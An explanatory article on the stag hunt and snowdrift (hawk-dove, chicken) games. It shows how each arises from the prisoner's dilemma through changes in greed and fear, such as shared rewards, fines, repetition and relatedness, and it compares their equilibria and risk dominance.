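# Stag Hunt and Snowdrift: How the Two Games Arise from the Prisoner's Dilemma and How They Differ

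## The two games and the prisoner's dilemma

The stag hunt and the snowdrift game are two simple models of cooperation from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each game has two players, who decide at the same moment and without a binding agreement whether to cooperate (do their share of a joint task) or defect (look after themselves). In both games two cooperators do better than two defectors, but cooperation can still break down, for opposite reasons. A stag hunter who cooperates alone gets nothing, so a player who is unsure of the other may not risk cooperating. A driver blocked by a snowdrift has no need to shovel if they expect the other driver to clear it. Biologists usually call the snowdrift game hawk-dove, and economists and political scientists often call it chicken.

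The prisoner's dilemma, a much better known game than either, contains both problems at once. The notation for all of them comes from it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is named after two arrested suspects. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. In *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, Iyer and Killingback (2016) illustrate the game with two men who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. Giving blood lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, b. Suppose b is 4 and c is 2. If both men give, each gets 4 − 2 = 2. If neither gives, each gets 0. If only one gives, he gets −2 and the other gets 4.

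Game theorists call these numbers payoffs and label them with four letters. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting against a cooperator. R, the reward, goes to each of two cooperators, and P, the punishment, to each of two defectors. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a cooperator whose partner defects. Both players face the same options and payoffs, so the table lists only the payoffs of the player who picks the row.

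| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R | S |
| **Defect** | T | P |

A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, as in the blood example (4, 2, 0, −2).

A player's best reply to a partner's action is whichever action has the highest payoff against it. If the partner gives blood, keeping one's own yields 4 and giving yields 2. If the partner keeps his, keeping yields 0 and giving yields −2. Defecting is the best reply in both columns, which makes it a dominant strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best reply to the other, so neither player can gain by changing his choice alone. The only one here is mutual defection, which leaves both players with 0 when both could have had 2. Iyer and Killingback define a social dilemma as a game with at least one such "socially inefficient" equilibrium.

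In *Free Riders*, the economist Robert Sugden (2005) argues that a player in a single-round prisoner's dilemma cannot sensibly expect to defect while the partner cooperates. The player's only threat is to refuse to cooperate, and if the partner believes this threat, the partner will defect too. The snowdrift game differs in that one player can free-ride on the other's cooperation.

### Hunters and rowers

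The stag hunt goes back to a passing remark in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Rousseau writes that when people hunted a deer together, each understood that "he must remain faithful to his post", but if a hare ran within reach, he would go after it without scruple. The philosopher Skyrms (2004) points out in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* that Rousseau leaves a good deal open, including how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer. If the hare were worth more, everyone would do best to chase hares and there would be no dilemma.

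Skyrms gives specific payoffs for the stag hunt. Each of two hunters chooses deer or hare. A hunter who chooses hare needs no help and gets 3, whatever the other hunter does. If both choose deer, each gets 4, but a hunter who goes after the deer alone gets 0. In the table's notation, R is 4, S is 0, and T and P are both 3.

In the stag hunt, a hunter's best choice depends on what the partner does. If the partner hunts deer, hunting deer yields 4 and hunting hare yields 3. If the partner hunts hare, hunting hare still yields 3, but hunting deer yields 0. Neither action is dominant, and the game has two Nash equilibria, one where both hunt deer and one where both hunt hare. Since nobody gains by deserting a reliable partner, a hunter who chooses hare does so out of doubt about the other, which is why Skyrms describes the choice as a matter of trust.

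He finds the same structure in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two men in a boat have an oar each. If both row, they get where they want to go, but a man who rows alone wastes his effort. In another of Hume's examples, two neighbours agree to drain a meadow they own in common. They manage it because each can tell what the other is thinking and knows that the project fails if he shirks. Hume thought a thousand people could never agree on such a project.

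Economists came to the stag hunt through the question of how much a society ought to save. In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, Sen (1967) distinguished an "isolation paradox" from an "assurance problem". As Hammond (2008) explains in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, the isolation paradox is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, so each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. In the assurance problem, a player does best to cooperate if all the others cooperate, and to defect otherwise. The players need only the assurance that the others will cooperate, and Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, accordingly gives "Assurance Game" as another name for the game.

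Definitions of the stag hunt differ slightly on whether T can equal P. In Skyrms's example, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so T = P. But a hare hunter might do slightly better when the other hunts stag, because nobody competes for the hares, and then T > P. Skyrms counts this as a stag hunt too. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, a 2024 paper, requires T > P and defines the game by R > T > P > S. The looser ranking, R > T ≥ P > S, covers both versions.

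### Snow, hawks and doves

Hauert tells the story of the snowdrift game in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation* and credits the game to a 1986 book by Sugden. A blizzard has trapped two drivers on either side of a snowdrift. Each can get out and shovel or stay in the warm car. If both shovel, they share the work and drive home. If only one shovels, both still get home, but that driver does all the work. If neither shovels, both stay trapped until the snow melts in spring.

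Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, describe this in the same terms as the blood donation, with a benefit b for getting home and a cost c for clearing the road. Unlike in the blood donation, the person who does the work also gets the benefit, and two workers split the cost. Two shovellers therefore get b − c/2 each, a lone shoveller gets b − c, a driver who lets the other shovel gets b, and two idle drivers get 0. With b = 4 and c = 2, as before, R is 3, S is 2, T is 4 and P is 0.

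The snowdrift game has the same T and P as the blood donors' game, but R rises from 2 to 3 and S from −2 to 2. R is still below T, so a driver does best to stay in the car if the other shovels. S is now above P, however, so a driver does better to shovel alone if the other won't shovel. The ranking is T > R > S > P, and neither action is dominant. In each of the two pure-strategy equilibria, one driver shovels while the other stays in the car. Sugden rules out this kind of free riding in the prisoner's dilemma.

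Which driver gets it? The payoffs cannot settle that, because the two are in identical positions. One way to treat them alike is to let chance in. A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing at random, with fixed odds. Suppose each driver shovels with probability 2/3. Then shovelling earns on average 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2, or 8/3, and staying put earns 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 0, which is also 8/3. Neither driver can gain by changing the odds, so this too is a Nash equilibrium. The stag hunt has one of the same sort, at a probability of 3/4 for the deer: hunting it then earns 3/4 × 4 = 3, exactly the value of a hare. (The general formula comes later, with the comparison of the equilibria.)

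The hawk-dove game came instead from the study of animal fights. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and the horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males must kneel to fight with them. The usual explanation for this restraint had been that all-out fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, doubted that natural selection often works for the good of a species, and looked for an advantage to the individual animal. They simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies. These included Hawk, which always fights dangerously, and Mouse, which never does and retreats from an opponent who does, but Dove was not yet among them.

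Their main conclusion concerned animals that hit back when attacked. But if we take only Mouse and Hawk from their results and treat Mouse as the cooperator, the payoffs follow the snowdrift ranking, T > R > S > P. A Hawk against a Mouse averaged 80 points (T), two Mice 29 each (R), a Mouse against a Hawk 19.5 (S), and two Hawks −19.5 each (P).

Later authors replaced Mouse with Dove and the simulation with a formula. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (Cassese, 2018) describes a version in which two animals compete for a prize worth V. Two doves share the prize, and a dove leaves it to a hawk. Two hawks fight, and the loser suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C. Because C is larger than V, each hawk's expected payoff, (V − C)/2, is negative. The table compares the two versions.

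| Payoff | Snowdrift | with b = 4, c = 2 | Hawk-dove | with V = 2, C = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | b | 4 | V | 2 |
| R | b − c/2 | 3 | V/2 | 1 |
| S | b − c | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 0 | (V − C)/2 | −2 |

Adding 2 to every number in the last column gives the snowdrift payoffs. Adding the same amount to every payoff does not change how any two actions compare, so the two games are strategically the same. In general, setting V = c and C = 2b − c and then adding b − c to every payoff gives the snowdrift payoffs.

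Both recipes cover only some of the games with this ranking, because both make T − R equal to R − S, which the ranking does not require. This equality means that the two drivers together earn the same total whether one of them shovels or both do. It does not hold for the Mouse and Hawk scores, where T − R is 51 and R − S is 9.5.

Chicken is also the same game. In MathWorld's *Chicken Game*, each player either yields or persists, each wants the other to yield, and both get their worst outcome if neither yields. The best-known example is probably the car race towards a cliff in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, which EvoLudo, Hauert's collection of online tutorials, mentions. The tutorial also remarks that the names "hawk-dove" and "chicken" hide the link with cooperation, which is fair, because hawks and doves divide something that already exists, whereas a driver who shovels snow produces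 something the other driver can use.

### Greed and fear

In these games, a player's best reply to a cooperator depends on how T compares with R, and the best reply to a defector depends on how P compares with S. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a 2016 paper on cooperation among organisations, calls T − R greed and P − S fear. It uses both words only for payoff differences, not for what players feel. Greed is present when T exceeds R, and fear is present when P exceeds S. *The Shared Reward Dilemma* (Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues, 2007) uses the same two comparisons to distinguish four games.

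| | No fear (S > P) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|
| **No greed (R > T)** | Harmony game | Stag hunt |
| **Greed (T > R)** | Snowdrift game | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the harmony game, cooperation is dominant, so there is no dilemma. For the blood donors, greed and fear both equal 2, because giving blood lowers a donor's payoff by 2 whatever the other does. In the running examples, greed is −1 and fear is 3 in the stag hunt, while greed is 1 and fear is −2 in the snowdrift game. The full payoff rankings contain slightly more information than the signs of greed and fear (the snowdrift ranking also places R above S, for instance), but the signs are enough to determine the best replies.

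The stag hunt is often called a coordination game because each player does best by matching the other's move, and the snowdrift game an anti-coordination game because each does best by choosing the opposite move.

The same story can fall in different cells of the table, depending on its costs. In Iyer and Killingback's rowing game, one rower can bring the boat in alone, but too late for a party that both men want to attend. With their b at 4, arriving is worth 2 to each man, the party is worth another 6 to each if both row, and rowing costs c. If c is 4, the payoffs are R = 4, T = 2, P = 0 and S = −2, which is a stag hunt. If c is 1, a man should row even if his friend will not, which is harmony. If c is 7, he should not row even if his friend does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Doebeli and Hauert note that the snowdrift game also turns into a prisoner's dilemma when clearing the road costs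 more than getting home is worth, but less than twice as much. If getting home is worth b = 4 and clearing the road costs c = 5, a lone shoveller gets −1, which is less than the 0 he gets if nobody shovels.

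## How a reward turns a prisoner's dilemma into either game

A higher cost can turn a snowdrift game into a prisoner's dilemma, and a reward for cooperating can do the reverse. Cuesta and colleagues study a fixed reward that comes from outside the game and that all cooperators have to share. Their examples of outside sources include governments that offer tax deductions, companies that reward customers for information about their habits, and species that give extra resources to partner organisms that cooperate with them.

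### A sum to share

Two players first play a prisoner's dilemma with the usual ranking, T > R > P > S. An outsider then divides a sum ρ equally among those who cooperated. Two cooperators therefore get R + ρ/2 each, and a lone cooperator gets S + ρ. Defectors get nothing extra, so T and P stay the same.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R + ρ/2 | S + ρ |
| **Defect** | T | P |

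The reward ρ reduces greed from T − R to T − R − ρ/2 and fear from P − S to P − S − ρ. Fear falls twice as fast as greed because a cooperator keeps the whole reward when the partner defects but splits it when the partner cooperates. Greed becomes negative when ρ exceeds 2(T − R), and fear becomes negative when ρ exceeds P − S.

In a prisoner's dilemma without a reward, greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are both positive. A very small reward leaves both positive, and a very large one removes both, which makes the game a harmony game. An intermediate reward produces a stag hunt if it removes only greed, and a snowdrift game if it removes only fear. As the reward grows, the game therefore passes through a stag hunt if 2(T − R) is smaller than P − S, and through a snowdrift game if it is larger.

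Cuesta and colleagues reduce the five numbers T, R, P, S and ρ to two. The defection ratio, ζ (zeta), is greed divided by fear in the original dilemma, or (T − R)/(P − S). The scaled reward, δ (delta), is ρ divided by the smallest reward that makes full cooperation an equilibrium. With two players this smallest reward is 2(T − R), so greed disappears at δ = 1. Fear disappears at ρ = P − S, and dividing this by 2(T − R) gives δ = 1/(2ζ).

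| Game | In terms of ρ | In terms of δ and ζ |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | ρ below both P − S and 2(T − R) | δ below both 1/(2ζ) and 1 |
| Snowdrift game | P − S < ρ < 2(T − R) | 1/(2ζ) < δ < 1 |
| Stag hunt | 2(T − R) < ρ < P − S | 1 < δ < 1/(2ζ) |
| Harmony game | ρ above both P − S and 2(T − R) | δ above both 1/(2ζ) and 1 |

If ζ is more than 1/2, then 1/(2ζ) is less than 1, so fear ends before greed and the dilemma becomes a snowdrift game as the reward grows, before it becomes harmony. If ζ is less than 1/2, greed ends first and the dilemma becomes a stag hunt on the way to harmony. If ζ is exactly 1/2, greed and fear end together and the dilemma turns directly into harmony. The dividing value is 1/2 and not 1 because a lone cooperator receives twice as much reward as each of two cooperators. A dilemma can therefore become a snowdrift game even when fear is stronger than greed,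 for example when fear is 4 and greed is 3.

These conditions cover only greed and fear, but the snowdrift ranking also puts R above S. With the reward added, that holds only while ρ is below 2(R − S). If T − R is larger than R − S, the top of the snowdrift range lies above this limit, and in that part of the range each player would rather cooperate alone and keep the whole reward than cooperate with a partner. Some definitions of a social dilemma exclude such cases. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, require R to exceed the average of T and S, which means that R − S must exceed T − R. Both examples that follow meet this condition.

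### One dilemma for each route

Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Greed is 2 and fear is 1, so ζ is 2. A reward of 1 eliminates fear, and a reward of 4 eliminates greed. Rewards between these amounts produce a snowdrift game. At ρ = 2, for instance, δ is 1/2 and the payoffs are as follows:

| ρ = 2 | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
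| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

A player whose partner cooperates still does better by defecting, which earns 5 instead of 4. But if the partner defects, the reward now makes cooperating the better choice, because it earns 2 instead of 1.

If T stays at 5 and S at 0, but R is 4 and P is 3, then greed is 1, fear is 3, and ζ is 1/3. A player gains little by exploiting a cooperator and loses a lot by being exploited. Greed disappears at a reward of 2 and fear at a reward of 3, so the game is a stag hunt only in the narrow range between them. At ρ = 2.5, δ is 1.25 and the payoffs are:

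| ρ = 2.5 | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 + 1.25 = 5.25 | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 3 |

Here a player does best to cooperate with a cooperator, which yields 5.25 instead of 5, and to defect against a defector, which yields 3 instead of 2.5. The reward makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection is still one too. The two dilemmas appear again below as the 5-3-1-0 and 5-4-3-0 dilemmas, named for their payoffs in the order T, R, P, S.

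### Where the money comes from

Players fund many rewards themselves, although assuming an outside sponsor simplifies the algebra. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) adds a shared reward to a volunteer's dilemma, a group game in which everyone benefits if enough members bear a cost. Its equations are the same whether an outsider funds the reward or all the players make compulsory contributions. This is because, if each of two players has to pay ρ/2 whatever they do, all four payoffs fall by ρ/2 and the differences between them stay the same.

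This holds only if the players pay even when nobody cooperates. Suppose instead that each pays ρ/2 only when there is a cooperator to reward. Two cooperators then pay as much as they receive, so R is unchanged. A lone cooperator gains a net ρ/2, a defector facing a cooperator loses ρ/2, and two defectors pay nothing. Greed and fear both fall by ρ/2, so whichever was smaller at the start reaches zero first, and the dividing value of ζ moves from 1/2 to 1. Cuesta and colleagues leave rewards funded by the players to later work and expect very rich results, but with two players, at least, the effect on the type of game is easy to work out.

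### The same amount for each cooperator

A simpler scheme pays every cooperator a fixed amount h, regardless of how many cooperate. Cuesta and colleagues mention that this can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game, a stag hunt or a harmony game. The payment raises R and S by h, so greed and fear fall by the same amount. Greed disappears at h = T − R and fear at h = P − S. The dividing value is therefore ζ = 1. As h increases, the game passes through a snowdrift game if greed was the stronger incentive and through a stag hunt if fear was.

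Between ζ = 1/2 and ζ = 1, the two schemes lead to different games. For example, when T = 8, R = 5, P = 4 and S = 0, greed is 3, fear is 4 and ζ is 3/4. A shared reward of 5 changes the payoffs to T = 8, R = 7.5, S = 5 and P = 4, which is a snowdrift game. A fixed reward of 3.5 per cooperator changes them to R = 8.5, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 3.5, which is a stag hunt. If both players cooperate, removing greed costs the sponsor the same under either scheme, because the shared sum has to reach 2(T − R) and the fixed reward has to reach T − R for each player. At those levels, a player who cooperates alone receives twice as much under the shared scheme as under the fixed one.

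The contrast is clearest in the blood donors' game, generally known as the donation game, where greed and fear both equal the donor's cost c, so ζ is 1 whatever b and c are. A fixed reward h removes both when it passes c, turning the dilemma directly into a harmony game. A shared reward removes fear at c but greed only at 2c, so a reward between c and 2c produces a snowdrift game. For example, with b = 4 and c = 2, a shared reward of 3 gives T = 4, R = 3.5, S = 1 and P = 0.

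Neither threshold depends on the benefit b. Whether a player receives b depends only on what the partner does, so b adds the same amount to the payoffs from cooperating and defecting. Cuesta and colleagues point out that when the underlying dilemma is a donation game, the equilibrium of the shared reward game depends only on ρ and c. They also note an analogous result in the spatial version studied in *Emergence and resilience of cooperation in the spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2007).

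In *Transforming the Dilemma*, Taylor and Nowak (2007) call the condition T − R = P − S "equal gains from switching", meaning that a player gains the same amount by switching from cooperation to defection whether the partner cooperates or defects. The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma that meets this condition, so reducing its greed and fear by equal amounts can never turn it into a stag hunt or a snowdrift game.

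### Playing again

If the players expect to meet again, the dilemma can change without anyone paying them. Skyrms finds this idea in Thomas Hobbes and David Hume. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes replies to a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes objects that others will accept such a person into their society only by mistake. Hume writes that he helps someone he feels no kindness toward because he expects help in return.

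Skyrms illustrates the argument with a prisoner's dilemma in which T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. After each round, the players play another with probability 0.6, so they play 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 rounds on average. Each player chooses one of two strategies for the whole series. Always Defect defects in every round. Trigger cooperates until the other player defects, and defects from then on. When Trigger meets Always Defect, Trigger cooperates and Always Defect defects in the first round. After that, both defect for an average of 1.5 rounds.

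| | Partner plays Trigger | Partner plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 | 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 |
| **Always Defect** | 4 + 1.5 × 2 = 7 | 2.5 × 2 = 5 |

If we treat Trigger as cooperation, this is a stag hunt, with R = 7.5, T = 7, P = 5 and S = 4. Greed has fallen from 1 to −0.5, and fear is still 1.

Fear survives because a Trigger player who meets a permanent defector loses P − S in the first round and never gets it back, since both players get P in every later round. Greed can disappear, because someone who defects on a Trigger player gains T − R once but forgoes R − P in every round that follows. If w is the probability of another round, an average of w/(1 − w) rounds follow, and the loss outweighs the gain when w exceeds (T − R)/(T − P). Taylor and Nowak derive this threshold for tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's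 last move. Against these opponents it earns the same as Trigger. In Skyrms's example the threshold is 1/2, and he notes that below it the repeated game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt but not into a snowdrift game, at least if these are the only two strategies available. Taylor and Nowak mention that many others are conceivable. Skyrms concludes that the prospect of future rounds only replaces one problem of cooperation with another. A player who will not risk the first round can still reasonably choose Always Defect.

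Reputation works the same way. Suppose players meet only once, but a cooperator has a probability q of knowing that a partner is a defector and then refuses to cooperate. Taylor and Nowak find that greed ends when q passes the same threshold, (T − R)/(T − P). Fear shrinks to (1 − q)(P − S), because a cooperator who recognises a defector loses nothing, but it stays positive as long as some defectors go unrecognised. Ale and colleagues likewise find that in the donation game, when partners meet at random, always defecting remains stable even where tit-for-tat is also stable.

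Ito and Tanimoto (2018), in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, plot such changes with fear on one axis and greed on the other, each divided by R − P. Their worked example happens to be Skyrms's dilemma, in which both start at 1. If the chance of another round is only 0.2, fear falls to 0.8 and greed to 0.6, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. At Skyrms's chance of 0.6, the same formulas give 0.4 for fear and −0.2 for greed. Fear falls on this scale because the whole series of rounds is worth more, while the loss in the first round stays the same. Ito and Tanimoto also reported that reputation never turns one type of game into another. They withdrew that claim in *Correction to 'Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes'* (2020), which treats reputation and repetition as the same mechanism.

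### Relatives and hunting partners

Kinship reduces both incentives. Taylor and Nowak use a method from John Maynard Smith in which an individual adds r times its relative's payoff to its own, where r is their relatedness, a number from 0 to 1. They divide the result by 1 + r so that the pair's total stays the same. R and P do not change, but T falls to (T + rS)/(1 + r) and S rises to (S + rT)/(1 + r).

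For full siblings, r is usually 1/2. This turns the 5-3-1-0 dilemma into a snowdrift game, with T = 3.33, R = 3, S = 1.67 and P = 1. It turns the 5-4-3-0 dilemma into a stag hunt, with R = 4, T = 3.33, P = 3 and S = 1.67. In general, as r rises, a dilemma first becomes a stag hunt if R + P is larger than T + S, and a snowdrift game if it is smaller. The two sums are equal when P − S = T − R, which is the dividing line ζ = 1. Taylor and Nowak find the same line when cooperation spreads through competition between groups or on networks of neighbours.

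Relatedness cannot turn every prisoner's dilemma into a harmony game. In the 5-4-3-0 dilemma, fear would end only at r = 1.5, but relatedness cannot exceed 1. Even if the partners are genetically identical, a cooperator and a defector average 2.5, less than the 3 each would get if both defected.

These mechanisms all change how often or with whom an encounter takes place, but not its payoffs. *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (Király, Varga and Garay, 2026) lets the payoffs evolve. Pairs of predators attack a herd, and each animal either stalks or chases. Chasing is the cooperative choice because it is more demanding and also makes the partner's hunt more likely to succeed. In the paper's numerical example, an animal of size m can eat an amount m and can catch prey of size m³. The size of the prey it can catch therefore increases faster with body size than the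 amount it can eat, so predators larger than 1 leave meat that an unsuccessful partner can scavenge.

Between sizes of about 0.58 and 1, the hunters are in a prisoner's dilemma. An animal whose partner stalks can raise its own chance of a kill from 0.1 to 0.2 by chasing, but the extra meat is worth less than the extra cost. At size 1 the extra meat and the extra cost are equal. Above size 1 there are leftovers. Chasing raises the stalking partner's chance of a kill from 0.1 to 0.425, so the chaser has more to scavenge when its own hunt fails. This ends fear, and the game becomes hawk-dove. Greed lasts until size √2, about 1.41, where one kill is enough to feed both animals. Evolution favours larger size throughout this range, so the population moves from a prisoner's dilemma through hawk-dove games to harmony without any outside reward. Király and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate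 the method and do not offer the model as an account of how real lions came to hunt together.

### Fines, subsidies and side payments

A sponsor who can see what both players did can do more than reward every cooperator. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) argues that cooperation becomes more likely if players gain more from mutual cooperation, gain less from exploiting a partner, lose less when exploited, or lose more from mutual defection. The first two changes reduce greed and the last two reduce fear.

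A fine might fall only on a player who defects on a cooperator, perhaps because the authorities act only when a victim complains and mutual defection has no victim. Such a fine lowers only T. A fine larger than T − R removes greed, but fear remains however large the fine is, because P and S don't change. A fine of 2.5 turns the 5-3-1-0 dilemma into a stag hunt with R = 3, T = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0. A shared reward would have turned the same dilemma into a snowdrift game.

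A subsidy for cooperators whose partner defects raises only S. It removes fear if it exceeds the original P − S, but it doesn't change greed. A shared reward would turn the 5-4-3-0 dilemma into a stag hunt, whereas a subsidy of 3.5 turns it into a snowdrift game with T = 5, R = 4, S = 3.5 and P = 3.

Jervis describes a real proposal of this second kind, from Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) in the 1970s. A "safety net" would have guaranteed white residents a fair payment for their property if they left the country, and this was likely to make them stay. Without it, anyone who expected a mass departure would want to leave early, because late leavers would get less for their property and have more trouble finding a country to take them. The guarantee raises S, the payoff for staying while others leave. Jervis calls the residents' situation a prisoner's dilemma with many players, but he also assumes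 that all of them are willing to stay if most of the others do. That makes it an assurance problem, in which fear is the only obstacle the guarantee has to remove.

A fine on every defector, whatever the partner does, lowers both T and P. It reduces greed and fear by the same amount, so it changes the type of game just as a fixed reward for every cooperator does, although the two differ in who pays.

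Players can also pay each other. In *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, an experimental study, each player first makes a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating, and then both play the dilemma knowing the offers. If the dilemma is symmetric and both offer h, T falls by h and S rises by h, while R stays the same because two cooperators pay each other equal amounts. Greed and fear again fall equally. In the asymmetric dilemmas the study used, every pair of offers that could sustain cooperation between players who foresee the second stage turns the dilemma into a coordination game, so the players still have to trust each other to cooperate.

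The table compares the main changes for the two example dilemmas and sorts games only by greed and fear. A very heavy fine can push T below P, and a very large subsidy can push S above R, without changing any best reply.

| Change | 5-3-1-0 dilemma | 5-4-3-0 dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | Snowdrift game from 1 to 4 | Stag hunt from 2 to 3 |
| Fixed reward per cooperator, or fine per defector | Snowdrift game from 1 to 2 | Stag hunt from 1 to 3 |
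| Probability of another round | Stag hunt above 1/2 | Stag hunt above 1/2 |
| Relatedness | Snowdrift game from 1/4 to 2/3 | Stag hunt above 1/4 |
| Fine for defecting on a cooperator | Stag hunt above 2 | Stag hunt above 1 |
| Subsidy for a lone cooperator | Snowdrift game above 1 | Snowdrift game above 3 |

### Swapping ranks

All this can be described without amounts by ranking each player's four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In a prisoner's dilemma, T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 1. Bruns (2018) shows in *From Tragedy to Win-win* that swapping the two best outcomes, so that R ranks above T, gives a stag hunt, while swapping the two worst, so that S ranks above P, gives chicken. Making both swaps gives the harmony game, which he calls Concord, so stag hunt and chicken are each one swap away from harmony.

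Bruns suggests that enforceable sanctions against defection, or rewards for cooperation, could swap the top two payoffs and so produce a stag hunt. They could, but to predict which swap will happen first, we need the sizes of greed and fear, or at least their ratio, as well as the ranks. In the 5-3-1-0 dilemma, a fine of 1.5 on every defector lowers T to 3.5 and P to −0.5, while R stays at 3 and S at 0. The bottom two payoffs have swapped but the top two have not, so the game is now chicken.

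The ranks are more useful when a change affects only one player, so that the two players have different payoffs. Suppose that in the 5-3-1-0 dilemma only one player, Ann, can claim a subsidy of 2 for cooperating alone. Her partner Ben still has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and defects whatever she does. Ann now does better to cooperate, which gets her 2 instead of 1, and Ben gets 5. Bruns lists this game as Called Bluff. If instead Ann alone faces a fine of 3 for defecting on a cooperator, her payoffs are those of a stag hunt, and she would do best to cooperate if Ben did. But Ben still defects, so Ann does too, and both get 1, as they did without the fine.

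## The equilibria compared

When two players meet only once, each can use only the payoffs and a guess about the other to decide what to do. Two stag hunters agree on which equilibrium is better, since each gets 4 when both hunt deer and 3 when both hunt hare. Two drivers at a snowdrift rank their pure equilibria in opposite order, because in each one the driver who shovels gets 2 and the other gets 4.

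Wrong guesses also have different consequences in the two games. If one hunter goes after deer and the other after hare, the deer hunter gets 0, while the hare hunter still gets the 3 he expected. If two drivers both guess wrong, they either both shovel and get 3 each, or both stay put and get 0.

### One formula for both games

Suppose a player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability x. Cooperating then earns xR + (1 − x)S on average, and defecting earns xT + (1 − x)P. The two are equal when (1 − x)(S − P) = x(T − R), and solving for x gives

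x* = (S − P) / (S − P + T − R).

This is the probability of cooperation in the mixed equilibrium. In the running examples it gives the values found earlier, −3/−4 = 3/4 for the stag hunt and 2/3 for the snowdrift game. The formula works for both games because S − P and T − R have the same sign in each, negative in the stag hunt and positive in the snowdrift game. In a prisoner's dilemma or a harmony game the signs differ, so no probability between 0 and 1 solves the equation. For the standard snowdrift game, with benefit b and cost c, x* is (b − c)/(b − c/2), and for hawk-dove it is 1 − V/C.

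Cooperating is the better choice above x* in the Stag Hunt and below x* in the Snowdrift game. A hunter should go after deer if the partner is more than 3/4 likely to do so, while a driver should shovel if the other driver is less than 2/3 likely to.

A larger shared reward favours cooperation in both games, but it raises x* in one and lowers it in the other. In the 5-3-1-0 dilemma, x* rises from 0 to 1 as the reward grows from 1 to 4, so players in the mixed equilibrium cooperate more often. In the 5-4-3-0 dilemma, x* falls from 1 to 0 as the reward grows from 2 to 3, so a player needs less confidence that the partner will cooperate in order to cooperate too.

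In the stag hunt, the mixed equilibrium x* is more useful as a threshold of confidence than as a prediction of what the hunters will do. If a hare becomes worth 3.6 instead of 3, x* rises to 0.9, so the hunters would, oddly, go after deer more often because hares had become more valuable. This happens because each hunter must hunt deer often enough to leave the other indifferent between deer and hares, and a more valuable hare raises the probability required. With hares worth 3, both hunters also earn only 3 on average, which they could get from hares without any risk. The equilibrium is also unstable in a large population, unlike the mixed equilibrium of the snowdrift game.

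### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In the stag hunt's two pure equilibria, both players hunt deer or both hunt hare. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used two criteria for choosing between equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does, as hunting deer does here. Risk dominance depends on what a player would lose by being the only one to switch. A hunter who switches to hare while the partner hunts deer loses R − T = 1, and one who switches to deer while the partner hunts hare loses P − S = 3. With two players, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of both players' losses. Hunting hare is therefore risk-dominant, since its product is 3 × 3 = 9 and that of hunting deer is 1 × 1 = 1.

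A simpler test for risk dominance in a symmetric game is to ask which action earns more on average against a partner who is equally likely to choose either one. Deer then earns 2 and hare earns 3, so hare is risk-dominant, as it is whenever x* is above 1/2. If a hare were worth less than 2, hunting deer would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

Cooperation has a higher threshold for being risk-dominant than for being an equilibrium. In the 5-4-3-0 dilemma, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once the shared reward reaches 2, but it is risk-dominant only above 8/3. In Skyrms's repeated dilemma, the corresponding thresholds for the chance of another round are 1/2 and 2/3. Skyrms uses a chance of 0.6, at which Always Defect is still risk-dominant.

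Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance absolute priority in games like this one. The case for it is that both hunters prefer the deer, both know this, and neither would gain by deserting the other. If rational players can work out which equilibrium to expect, it would be strange for them to settle on the one they both like less.

My partner and I would both prefer a deer, but I cannot conclude from this that my partner will hunt one. Skyrms notes that a player who always expects the worst would hunt hare, and so would a cautious player who thought their partner equally likely to hunt either animal. He concludes that rational players need some trust to hunt deer together.

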